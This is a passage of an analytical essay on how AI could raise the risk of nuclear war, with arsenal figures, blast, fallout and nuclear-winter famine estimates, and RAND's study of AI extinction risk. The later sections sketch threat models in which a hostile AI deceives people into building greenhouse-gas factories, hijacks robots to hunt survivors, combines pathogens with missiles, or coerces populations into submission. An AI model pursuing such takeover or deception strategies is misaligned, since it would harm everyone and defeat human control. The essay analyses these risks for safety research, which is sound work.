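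The publicly described uses are fairly modest. Scharre and Depp mention AI that helps protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack. According to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll described decision-support tools and wargames that quickly model possible missions, and software that detects signs of change long before an analyst would. He said that AI would not replace people for key decisions, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, also wanted AI to speed up decisions while keeping a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

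None of this gives a machine launch authority. Most of the public evidence comes from contracts and officials' speeches, which rarely show what is already in service. Much less is known about Russia and China.

### Warnings without context

Better software could make warnings more reliable. Agahi describes systems that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Software that detects unusual readings might have caught the faulty chip in 1980.

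But recognising a launch is easier than knowing what it means. A missile could be a test, a satellite launcher or the start of a war, and telling which may depend on politics, which sensors can't measure. Agahi warns that an AI assessment could influence a decision without conveying how uncertain it is. If software turns scattered signals into a single figure, such as "94% likely to be an attack", a president may not learn that the figure is based on data from one satellite.

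In 2026, American forces fighting Iran used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets much faster. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi uses this conventional strike to illustrate the danger of acting on intelligence that nobody has checked properly. Whatever part AI played in it, faster targeting leaves people less time to check, and the time for a nuclear decision is already very short.

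### Advice that narrows the options

A model that helps write the president's menu of prepared strikes can affect the decision long before a crisis, because a president under attack has little time to ask for a response that isn't on the menu.

Jensen and colleagues found this problem in their own test, where the arms-control questions offered only two answers, to cooperate or not. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions and let the models reject both answers, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. A military planning tool with a fixed set of options could likewise hide a diplomatic offer that a model would otherwise make.

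Payne's results suggest that a model might leave out concessions even when the format allows them. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An adviser who never proposed giving anything up would not have suggested that deal. Other advisers could supply the missing option, but they might not have time in a seven-minute decision.

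Jensen and colleagues warn that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could also make them seem normal. An official who sees a nuclear threat among the options in every exercise may come to see it as ordinary, although in Payne's games such threats usually provoked the other side.

### Over-trust in machine advice

People sometimes follow a machine's advice even when they have good reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. Rethink Priorities warns that leaders could nominally make the decision to launch while deferring to a system that wrongly reports an attack.

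Experiments outside the nuclear field show how strongly people can defer to machines. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire emergency in which a robot directed volunteers to an exit. All 26 followed it, although half of them had seen the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a computer aid sometimes followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People with the aid also monitored some instruments less well than people without it.

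Neither group was made up of missile-warning officers, who train for false alarms and can call other command posts. The officers of 1979 and 1980 rejected what their screens showed, but those screens displayed obvious contradictions. A modern system might resolve such contradictions before anyone saw them, sometimes in favour of the wrong sensor.

Even partial deference takes away much of the protection that a human in the loop provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer who examines the evidence rejects 90% of a machine's false warnings, but that half the time the officer accepts the machine's rating without examining anything. The share of false warnings that get past the officer is then

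0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

or 55%, compared with 10% for an officer who always checks. The procedure would look identical on paper. A more reliable machine can make this worse, because people who almost never catch it in an error have less reason to look for one.

An official who distrusts the system might make the opposite mistake and ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Officers would have to learn in training when to rely on the system, which is difficult if its failures are rare and unlike each other.

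### Forged evidence

An enemy or a terrorist group could also use AI to forge evidence for leaders to see. Correll said that states are already experimenting with fake videos and AI-assisted influence campaigns and investing heavily in ways to influence decisions. He warned in the same speech that controlling information may become as important as controlling territory, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026).

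A forged video of a missile launch would probably not be enough to start a war. Launch warnings come from dedicated satellites and radars, and officers would notice that these had detected nothing. Rethink Priorities lists it as an open question whether the sources leaders would actually use are vulnerable to such forgeries.

Forged evidence about the enemy's intentions seems more dangerous. In the earlier single-sensor example, an alarm had a 1% chance of being real when attacks were very unlikely, but a 91% chance when a crisis made an attack much more likely. A fake recording of a foreign leader ordering mobilisation could make officials believe they were in such a crisis. The next false alarm would then seem much more credible, even though nobody had tampered with the warning system. The forger would still need lucky timing, or have to keep the deception going until a false alarm occurred.

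### Sensors and weapons that threaten a second strike

A state that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early. AI could create that fear by helping an enemy find hidden launchers and submarines or disable weapons through cyberattacks. Rethink Priorities notes that the fear does not have to be justified. A government that wrongly believed its submarines could be found would feel the same pressure.

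Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on advanced AI, holds a strong version of this idea. He thinks a superintelligent system could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib doubt this because the weapons use fairly simple technology, their locations are closely guarded, and the sea limits how far a submarine's sound can carry useful information, however good the software that analyses it.

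An attacker would also have to destroy almost every submarine at once. If ten were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, it would have about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of destroying them all. The remaining 40% chance that at least one survives is far above the 9% chance of retaliation that was enough to deter the attacker in the earlier payoff example. To get below 9%, the attacker would need a success rate of more than 99% against each submarine. These figures assume that every surviving submarine would retaliate and that the attacker's successes are independent, which they would not be if a new sensor exposed the whole fleet.

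The Cold War also gives some reassurance. Rethink Priorities points out that the United States could reportedly track many Soviet submarines, and this did not lead to a nuclear strike. Missiles in silos do not depend on being hidden. However, a state that lost confidence in its submarines and relied more on silos would have to launch its silo missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

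The defender's attempts to protect itself could be the greater danger. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened state might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed the president. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile of weapons in place. Both measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised explosion, and a state might take them out of fear of a capability that its rival did not have.

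The United States is also interested in stopping missiles before they take off, an approach called "left of launch". It includes sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on launchers, and AI increasingly helps to predict launches, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. A false prediction would be even harder to correct than a false alarm, because radar can't check for a missile that hasn't been launched yet. If American forces attacked a nuclear launcher that was only taking part in an exercise, the other country would see a real attack on its arsenal and have to decide quickly whether to use its remaining weapons.

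AI might help cause a nuclear war without any connection to weapons or sensors. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war as one of the risks. A state that believed a rival was about to gain complete military superiority through advanced AI might attack before the rival's system was ready. This could happen even if the AI had no aims and could not copy itself, because the belief alone would give the state a motive.

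### Does influence matter more than authority?

Rethink Priorities gives rough weights to several ways in which AI might raise the risk of nuclear war. The last column of the table applies these weights to the organization's guess of a 30% overall increase, starting from an illustrative risk of 10% over 30 years.

| How AI raises the risk | Share of the increase | Percentage points added to a 10% risk |
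|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces seem less able to survive an attack | 45% | 1.35 |
| States delegate launch decisions | 30% | 0.9 |
| Leaders have worse information | 20% | 0.6 |
| Conventional autonomous weapons cause escalation | 5% | 0.15 |

By these figures, 70% of the added risk does not require anyone to give a machine launch authority. The share could be higher, because Rethink Priorities counts excessive deference to AI advice as a form of delegation. But the figures are one researcher's guesses and assume that no transformative AI arrives, so they illustrate the view more than they support it.

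The better argument is that AI's influence is already spreading and needs no dramatic decision. A government would have to rebuild its launch equipment to give a machine sole control, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge. Most of those promises don't rule out buying a program that summarises intelligence. Several states could also adopt such programs at once, even if none ever gives a machine sole control.

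A president swayed by an AI's advice can still wait, call Moscow or rely on submarines to retaliate later. Giving a machine sole control of nuclear missiles removes those options, so one such machine could be more dangerous than many flawed AI advisers.

Whether AI's influence on leaders or its sole control of missiles adds more risk depends on how likely sole control is. Barrett and colleagues' median estimates of the risk of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia range from 0.3% to 0.9% a year. If AI's influence raised that risk by a tenth, it would add 0.03 to 0.09 percentage points. A machine with sole control and a 1% annual chance of a mistaken launch would add as much only if the chance that some state had switched one on were 3% to 9%. Influence would therefore add more risk if that chance were below 3%, and sole control would add more if it were above 9%. A chance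 below 3% seems more plausible for the next few years, though a war that threatened to destroy a nuclear-armed government could change that quickly. The increase of a tenth is a guess, and AI's influence would lower the risk if it rejected more false alarms than it caused.

Influence is also harder to regulate. A state can forbid machines to launch missiles, but a ban on all AI in warning and planning would also remove software that detects broken sensors. A more practical rule would require sources of advice to be independent of each other. If the warning centre, the military staff and the president's advisers all used the same model, they might agree because it had made the same mistake three times. This could happen even if the model could not copy itself, because people would have installed it in all three places.

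## What a nuclear launch would do to civilisation

An AI with sole control of one country's ICBMs could fire at most several hundred warheads today, far fewer than the United States and Russia would use in a full war. The harm would depend mainly on whether the attacked country fired back. The largest scientific uncertainty is how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, because that smoke could cause a famine that kills many times more people than the explosions.

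### The missiles in 2026

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). About 9,745 were available to armed forces, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States, Russia and China own nearly all of the world's ICBMs.

| State | ICBM launchers | Warheads assigned to them | Warheads loaded on them | Assigned warheads as a share of all warheads |
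|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 800 | 400 | 6.6% |
| Russia | 324 | 1,092 | About 892 | 9.0% |
| China | 475 | 409 | Very few | 3.4% |
| Total | 1,199 | 2,301 | About 1,300 | 18.9% |

China has the most launchers but the fewest warheads to put on them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has built only about half the warheads it will need for its 320 new silo missiles. China keeps perhaps 34 warheads loaded on missiles, including those on submarines, and stores the rest. An AI that took over every Chinese launcher today would mostly control missiles without warheads.

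The Russian figures are the least certain, because Russia stopped sharing treaty data in 2023. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), a website that tracks the arsenal, calls the state of the old SS-18 missiles the biggest question. The 40 SS-18s in the estimate could carry 400 of the 1,092 warheads.

These numbers could soon rise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimates that the two countries could add hundreds of warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The United States has 400 spare ICBM warheads in storage.

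### One salvo and the retaliation

Each of the 400 loaded American ICBM warheads has an explosive power of 300 or 335 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Together they would release about 8,500 times as much energy as that bomb. The area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as

area ∝ yield<sup>2/3</sup>

so a 335-kiloton warhead has 22 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but destroys about eight times the area. By this measure, the whole salvo equals about 3,000 Hiroshimas.

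The United States and Russia have about 3,470 long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, so the American ICBM salvo is 12% of what they could fire at each other at short notice. They would probably not fire everything. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2025), a review that Congress requested, assumes that states would use about half their stockpiles and keep the rest to deter other countries. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, so if an AI began such a war by firing the 400 warheads on American ICBMs, people would fire the other 1,600.

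The harm from the first 400 warheads also depends on their targets. Russia has about 126 ICBM silos, most of them far from large cities. An attack on the silos would spread heavy fallout but burn few cities. The same warheads aimed at cities could kill tens of millions of people within a day and destroy Russia as a working state. If Russia did not retaliate, most other countries would still have their governments, ports and power stations. But Russia's leaders would probably take the launch for a deliberate American attack.

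### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion produces a flash of heat and then a blast wave. According to the National Academies, wooden buildings collapse at a blast pressure of about 5 pounds per square inch, and 10 to 12 pounds probably destroy most buildings of any kind. The heat from a one-megaton explosion lasts about ten seconds and can burn skin 12 miles away. It also ignites flammable materials, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines.

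In a firestorm, these fires merge, and the rising heat draws in strong winds from all sides. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by an agency of the US Congress, says a firestorm would probably kill a high proportion of the people in the area, some by suffocation in shelters. A conflagration spreads along a front, usually slowly enough for people who can walk to escape.

The firestorm in Hiroshima covered nearly 12 square kilometres. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, but the fire there covered only about a quarter of that area, possibly because there was less to burn and hills shielded parts of the city from the heat. Officials usually estimate deaths by assuming that the same share of people would die at each blast pressure as in Hiroshima. These estimates may be too low for modern weapons, which can start fires over a much larger area.

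Explosions near the ground also draw up soil and debris and make them radioactive. Most of the dangerous particles fall downwind within a day. Compared with one hour after the explosion, the radiation is about a tenth as strong after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. People who stayed in a basement or a thick-walled building for those two weeks would avoid most of the dose. Fallout could kill millions of people, but it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

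### Loss of power, trade and medicine

Many people who survived the explosions would die because nobody could treat them. The United States has only about 2,000 hospital beds for severe burns, and one explosion over a city could cause more than 10,000 such injuries. Without electricity, cities would also lose their water pumps, refrigeration and most communications.

Countries that no missile hit would still suffer from disrupted trade. A farmer in Brazil or Kenya may depend on imported fertiliser, fuel and machine parts, and many countries import much of their food. The National Academies warn that failures in supply chains, finance and communications could spread between countries, although the same connections could also bring help.

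Nobody can calculate these losses with any confidence. The Atomic Archive study noted that economists struggle to predict the American economy even in peacetime. A paper from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argues that past assessments tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that no one can yet assess all of its effects together.

### How smoke could cool the planet

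Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, which begins 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, can stay for years because there is almost no rain there. Enough soot in the stratosphere would darken and cool the whole planet, an effect scientists call nuclear winter.

Soot can also rise by absorbing sunlight and heating the air around it, which carries it upward. In early 2020, smoke from Australian wildfires climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres this way, according to the National Academies. But the world's wildfires emit about 3.9 million tonnes of soot every year without causing a nuclear winter, largely because most of it stays low enough for rain to remove.

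A simple product gives the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere:

*S* = *A* × *F* × *s* × *h*

Here *A* is the area burned, *F* is the fuel per unit of area, *s* is the share of the fuel that turns to soot, and *h* is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 warheads each burn 100 square kilometres of city, with 25 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Together, the fires would burn a billion tonnes of fuel. If 2% of that turns to soot and 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, 16 million tonnes would end up there.

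If the true values of *s* and *h* are half as large, the result is a quarter as large, or 4 million tonnes. Halving all four factors gives 1 million tonnes. Modest errors in individual factors can therefore combine to change the prediction from a worldwide disaster to an effect that is hard to measure.

The evidence for each factor leaves room for errors of this size:

- **Fuel.** One survey put the average for American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, but older estimates for city centres exceed 100.
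- **Soot.** An influential climate study by Toon and colleagues in 2019 assumed 20 grams per kilogram of fuel. A compilation of measurements from burning buildings recommends about 7.7 grams, and the figure for forests is about 0.5.
- **Height.** A firestorm is more likely than a conflagration to send smoke very high, but it is thought to need about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, roughly twice the American city average. Most climate studies assume that every warhead causes a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely.

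Most of these corrections reduce the estimated amount of soot, but accounting for moisture may increase it. Water vapour condensing in a smoke plume releases heat that can lift the smoke several kilometres higher, although the resulting rain also washes some of the smoke out.

### Estimates of famine

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known famine estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, then used the resulting weather to model harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and catches of fish. They assumed that international food trade stopped, and calculated how many people each country could keep alive on the food it had. They counted everyone else as without food.

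| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
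| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every scenario, hunger threatens many more people than the explosions kill. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from the world's crops fall by about 7% over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

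In these estimates, most of the famine comes from retaliation. In the largest war, each warhead produces about 34,000 tonnes of soot, so 400 warheads on cities would produce about 14 million tonnes. That is close to the second scenario, in which 926 million people go without food. The largest war leaves 5.3 billion without food, so more than four-fifths of the famine comes from warheads launched after the first 400. Retaliation's share might be smaller in practice, because American ICBM warheads are three times as powerful as those in the study and could burn more of each city. If the soot estimates are right, a machine that attacked cities might cause a global famine even without retaliation.

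The largest scenario uses 4,400 warheads, which is more than the two countries could launch at short notice today. They have 3,470 ready, and the National Academies' largest scenario uses 2,000. At the same rate of soot per warhead, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes of soot, which would leave somewhere between 2.5 and 5.3 billion people without food.

Some of the model's assumptions about food are pessimistic, such as that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places and that no country sells food to another. Rivers and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could prevent much of the famine by keeping trade open, planting hardier crops and giving people the grain that now feeds livestock. That would require much cooperation just after a nuclear war. But the model also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, which would make harvests worse.

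A 2025 crop study by Shi and colleagues broadly agrees with these results. They modelled maize at 38,572 locations around the world and found that production would fall by 7% with about 5 million tonnes of soot and by 80% with 165 million. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, which could raise the 80% loss to 87%. Switching to faster-growing varieties would recover some of the harvest. Both groups assumed that the soot would reach the stratosphere, so the agreement between their crop models is not evidence that it would.

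### The Los Alamos result and the replies

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged the soot estimates in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They simulated the fire from a single 15-kiloton explosion in detail, rather than assuming a firestorm, then multiplied the result by 100 to represent a war between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres. The team concluded that such a war was very unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

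The 3.7 million tonnes of soot calculated by Reisner's team is close to the 5 million in the smallest famine scenario, but it comes from far less fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, cities have to burn 250 million tonnes of fuel to produce 5 million tonnes of soot. Reisner's team deliberately chose an extreme value, assuming that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. If fuel is a little under half carbon, their 100 cities burned only about 8 million tonnes, roughly a thirtieth as much. The National Academies note that with realistic soot values, the Los Alamos fires would have had a negligible effect on the global climate.

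Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that Reisner's team had based its model on a suburban part of Atlanta, with far less to burn than a dense city in India or Pakistan. Reisner's team, at Los Alamos, then ran a simulation with much more fuel and stood by its conclusion. In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found a result between the two. The effect on climate was negligible if the smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres, but more intense fires sent more smoke to the upper atmosphere and caused more cooling.

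The first Los Alamos estimate is probably too low for the densest cities because it is based on a suburban fuel load, whereas the famine estimates are probably too high because they use high soot values and assume that every explosion causes a mass fire. All three teams modelled a fairly small war. In a war with thousands of larger warheads, a small amount of soot from each could still total a large amount. If Xia and colleagues overestimated soot tenfold, their largest war would still put 15 million tonnes into the stratosphere and leave roughly 900 million people without food. With the same tenfold reduction, a single salvo of 400 warheads would contribute only 1.4 million tonnes, well below the amount in their smallest scenario.

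A National Academies committee studied the dispute but did not settle it. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any of its four scenarios. It concluded that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well but know much less about how cities burn and how societies would react. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports that, when the study was released, the National Academies asked researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

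### Would civilisation collapse?

A full war between the United States and Russia would almost certainly destroy both as working states, along with much of Europe. Whether civilisation collapsed across most of the world would depend largely on how much the soot from burning cities cooled the climate. With little cooling, Latin America, Africa, Australia and much of Asia would face a severe economic depression and food shortages, but many of their governments could probably survive. With 150 million tonnes of soot, most countries would be unable to feed most of their people within two years, and probably only a few governments could keep control.

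No climate or economic model gives a probability of collapse. The nearest published figures are forecasts of mass death. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and 80 experts debated such risks for months. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%.

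### Would the survivors recover?

Past disasters give some reason to hope that civilisation could recover after a nuclear launch. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and most of its states survived. Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s. But the rest of Japan and the outside world helped Hiroshima rebuild, and nobody has seen an industrial civilisation recover after losing most of its trade, factories and specialists at once.

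The survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops, books and huge amounts of refined metal in the ruins. But people have already used up much of the most accessible coal and oil, which could make a second industrial revolution slower. These factors alone aren't enough to estimate how likely civilisation would be to recover.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. This is his own judgement after reading the evidence. Combined with the tournament's 4% to 8% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, his estimate implies that at least 97% of such wars would not end humanity's long-term prospects. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different people, and a war that killed most of humanity would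 be harder to recover from than one that killed a tenth.

### Would anyone be left?

Even in the worst famine estimate, about a billion people survive. Australia and New Zealand do fairly well in most nuclear-winter models because they are far from the likely targets, have mild ocean climates and grow much more food than they eat. Most of the soot would settle within about a decade, and temperatures would gradually recover.

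Famine also slows as the population falls. Suppose the world had four months of stored food for eight billion people, and 99% of them died. The same stocks would last the remaining 80 million people 400 months, or about 33 years. In reality, much of the food would rot, burn or be in the wrong place, and people would eat a lot of it before they died. But a small group with a full grain store, a fishing boat or a stretch of coast with a mild climate could survive on too little food to feed a city.

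Published estimates of extinction are accordingly much lower than those for mass death.

| Estimate | How it was made | Mass death from nuclear war by 2100 | Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | Median of an informal survey of participants | 10% (at least a billion deaths) | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median after months of debate | 4% (at least a tenth of humanity) | 0.07% |
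| Tournament nuclear experts, 2022 | Median after months of debate | 8% (at least a tenth of humanity) | 0.55% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough value for *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. It is 10% for the conference, about 2% for the superforecasters and about 7% for the experts. Dividing one median by another gives only an approximation, and none of these figures comes from a physical model. Several physical facts suggest a value towards the lower end, since nobody has described in detail how blast, fallout and cold would kill the last people in New Zealand.

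The respondents were presumably thinking of wars between governments, which stop when one side surrenders or both run out of weapons. An AI trying to kill everyone might continue attacking after the war, if it still had electricity and some way to reach the survivors.

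## Whether extinction would require machines that survive without people

A machine that starts a nuclear war has to work only until the missiles launch, but many people would probably survive. To kill the survivors, the machine, or something it had released, would have to keep doing harm for years. Three researchers at RAND concluded in 2025 that an AI could cause extinction only if it could run without human maintainers. Their critics reply that an AI in control of people would not need this ability, because those people could maintain it.

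### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are so adaptable, numerous and spread out that an AI should be unable to kill them all with any tool it might have. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

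They studied nuclear war, pathogens (disease-causing microbes) and climate change. The nuclear war case did not refute the hypothesis. Vermeer writes that even an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave survivors. It could not target everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison doesn't rule out extinction, since a smaller disaster might also kill every human. The famine models, in which about a billion people survive the worst case, are better evidence that some people would survive. A machine with sole control of America's loaded ICBMs would have only about 3% of the world's warheads.

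The other two threats, pathogens and climate change, came closer to being extinction risks. The team could not tell whether a pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but Vermeer and colleagues think that large enough amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but were unsure what AI would contribute.

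The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that people already know about. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion about AI, but it matters less for a machine in a missile bunker, because its weapon is already known.

### The four capabilities

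Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. An AI with sole control of missiles clearly has one of them.

| Capability | Would the missile machine have it? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Only if someone gave it that aim or it developed one; a faulty program has no aims |
| Control of the key physical systems | Yes for the missiles, but not for power stations, factories or other countries' weapons |
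| The power to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Not needed for a launch; a simple program would lack it, and an isolated one could hardly use it |
| Operation without human maintainers | Only until its fuel and spare parts ran out |

By this standard, the missile machine could not cause extinction. But extinction may not require an aim. Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Yet the team also warned, according to The Sociable, that the survivors of a collapse could be at high risk of extinction from the next natural catastrophe. If a software fault started the war and an asteroid killed the survivors, humanity would go extinct without anything having aimed at it, possibly centuries after the machine stopped working.

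The size of this risk depends on how long the survivors remain weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural disaster capable of killing a small population without modern technology happens once in 100,000 years on average. The chance of at least one during a recovery that takes *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−*t*/100,000</sup>

or about 1% for a recovery of 1,000 years and 10% for one of 10,000 years. People took more than 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first steam engines, but survivors with books and scrap metal would presumably need less time. This route to extinction is therefore possible without any of the other three capabilities, though it seems unlikely.

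*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives another reason to doubt that an AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it. Machines can operate in a much wider range of conditions than people can survive. An AI that transformed the Earth for its own purposes, and that nobody could stop, might gradually change the air, temperature or water until people could no longer live there. But it would have to run industry on a planetary scale while the people around it were dying, so on this argument, its ability to run without human maintainers matters even more. A machine that can only launch missiles changes the environment once and then cannot change it further.

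### Hunting the survivors

If an AI that controlled nuclear missiles were trying to kill everyone, its inability to copy itself would start to matter after the launch. With its missiles gone, it would have to find the survivors on remote islands and in mountain valleys and send robots to kill them. It would also need electricity and a way to repair or replace whatever broke.

The AI might not have to build the first robots. Another RAND paper warns that a single software update could make millions of robots in ordinary use serve a hostile AI. But those robots would wear out. In the growth factor used earlier for copies and robots, 1 + *b* − *d*, machines that cannot make replacements have *b* = 0, so their number can only fall. If the AI took over 10,000 robots that could travel and kill, and 40% of those still working broke down for good each year, about 60 would still work after ten years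 and probably none after 20.

The survivors, by contrast, heal and have children. A hidden population of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would number about 13,500 after a century. The machine would have to kill them all very quickly, because a long pursuit favours the side that can reproduce. Hawkins's emphasis on replication is most convincing here, because a machine that cannot replace its parts can start a catastrophe but would struggle to hunt people for decades.

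### Weapons that spread or last by themselves

An AI that used a pathogen would not need to copy itself, because the pathogen would multiply inside its victims. This fits Hawkins's argument about self-replication, but it also means that checking whether an AI can copy itself would miss this danger.

A pathogen would still have trouble reaching everyone. Vermeer points out that one that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The number of survivors is

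*N* × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *L*)]

where *N* is the world's population, *u* is the share of people who never catch the disease, and *L* is the share of infected people who die. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, 80,000 people would survive if one person in 100,000 avoided it. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the team thinks an AI would have to take further action against them. By then, the power stations and data centres it relied on would almost certainly have shut down.

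Vermeer and colleagues add that an attacker might combine methods, for example by launching nuclear weapons at population centres that survived a pandemic. An AI that controlled missiles could be dangerous as part of such an attack. But it would have to keep the missiles ready while the people who maintained them were dying, and find out where the survivors were. Missiles are also much less effective against a few families on a coast than against towns.

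An AI that used powerful greenhouse gases to cause extinction would not have to copy itself. According to Vermeer, the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the heating would continue long after any machine had stopped. The case for requiring the fourth capability, survival without human maintainers, is weakest here. The Sociable's list of what the team thought this scenario required at a minimum includes large-scale production, concealment and the aim of extinction, but not survival without maintainers. People would run the factories themselves without knowing what the gases were for, and would have to remain deceived until it was too late. That would be extremely difficult. But if the physics is right, extinction does not strictly require machines that outlast people, only harm that continues without them, such as the heating from these gases.

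### Does an AI have to kill people to win?

The Observatory's main reply to RAND is that a conqueror seldom needs to kill a whole population, only to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about 0.013% of the population. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked.

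The same share of today's world population would be about one million people. Aguirre gives a figure of 200,000 deaths for one explosion over San Francisco, and at that rate five warheads could kill a million. If the Dutch ratio applied to the whole world, a machine that controlled nuclear missiles would have far more destructive power than it needed.

However, the bombing was not the only cause of the surrender. German troops had invaded four days earlier and already held much of the country, and German commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Many other soldiers and civilians died in the fighting, so the share of the population killed before the surrender was higher than 0.013%. The surrender also didn't end all resistance, as the queen and the government went to London and continued the war from there.

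Keeping control of the Netherlands was also much harder than obtaining its surrender. Germany needed soldiers, police and the cooperation of many Dutch officials, and it lost control after five years because other countries defeated it. A machine that controlled missiles would have no soldiers or police. It could destroy a second city if people disobeyed, but it would need someone to tell it whether they had obeyed, and each missile it fired would leave it with fewer to use as a threat.

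The occupation does support another part of the Observatory's argument. The occupiers used Dutch population records, police and railways to deport and murder more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. Control made mass murder far easier. But the killing required thousands of people to carry it out, and about a quarter of the intended victims survived. An AI that used people to kill other people would eventually run out of people to do the killing.

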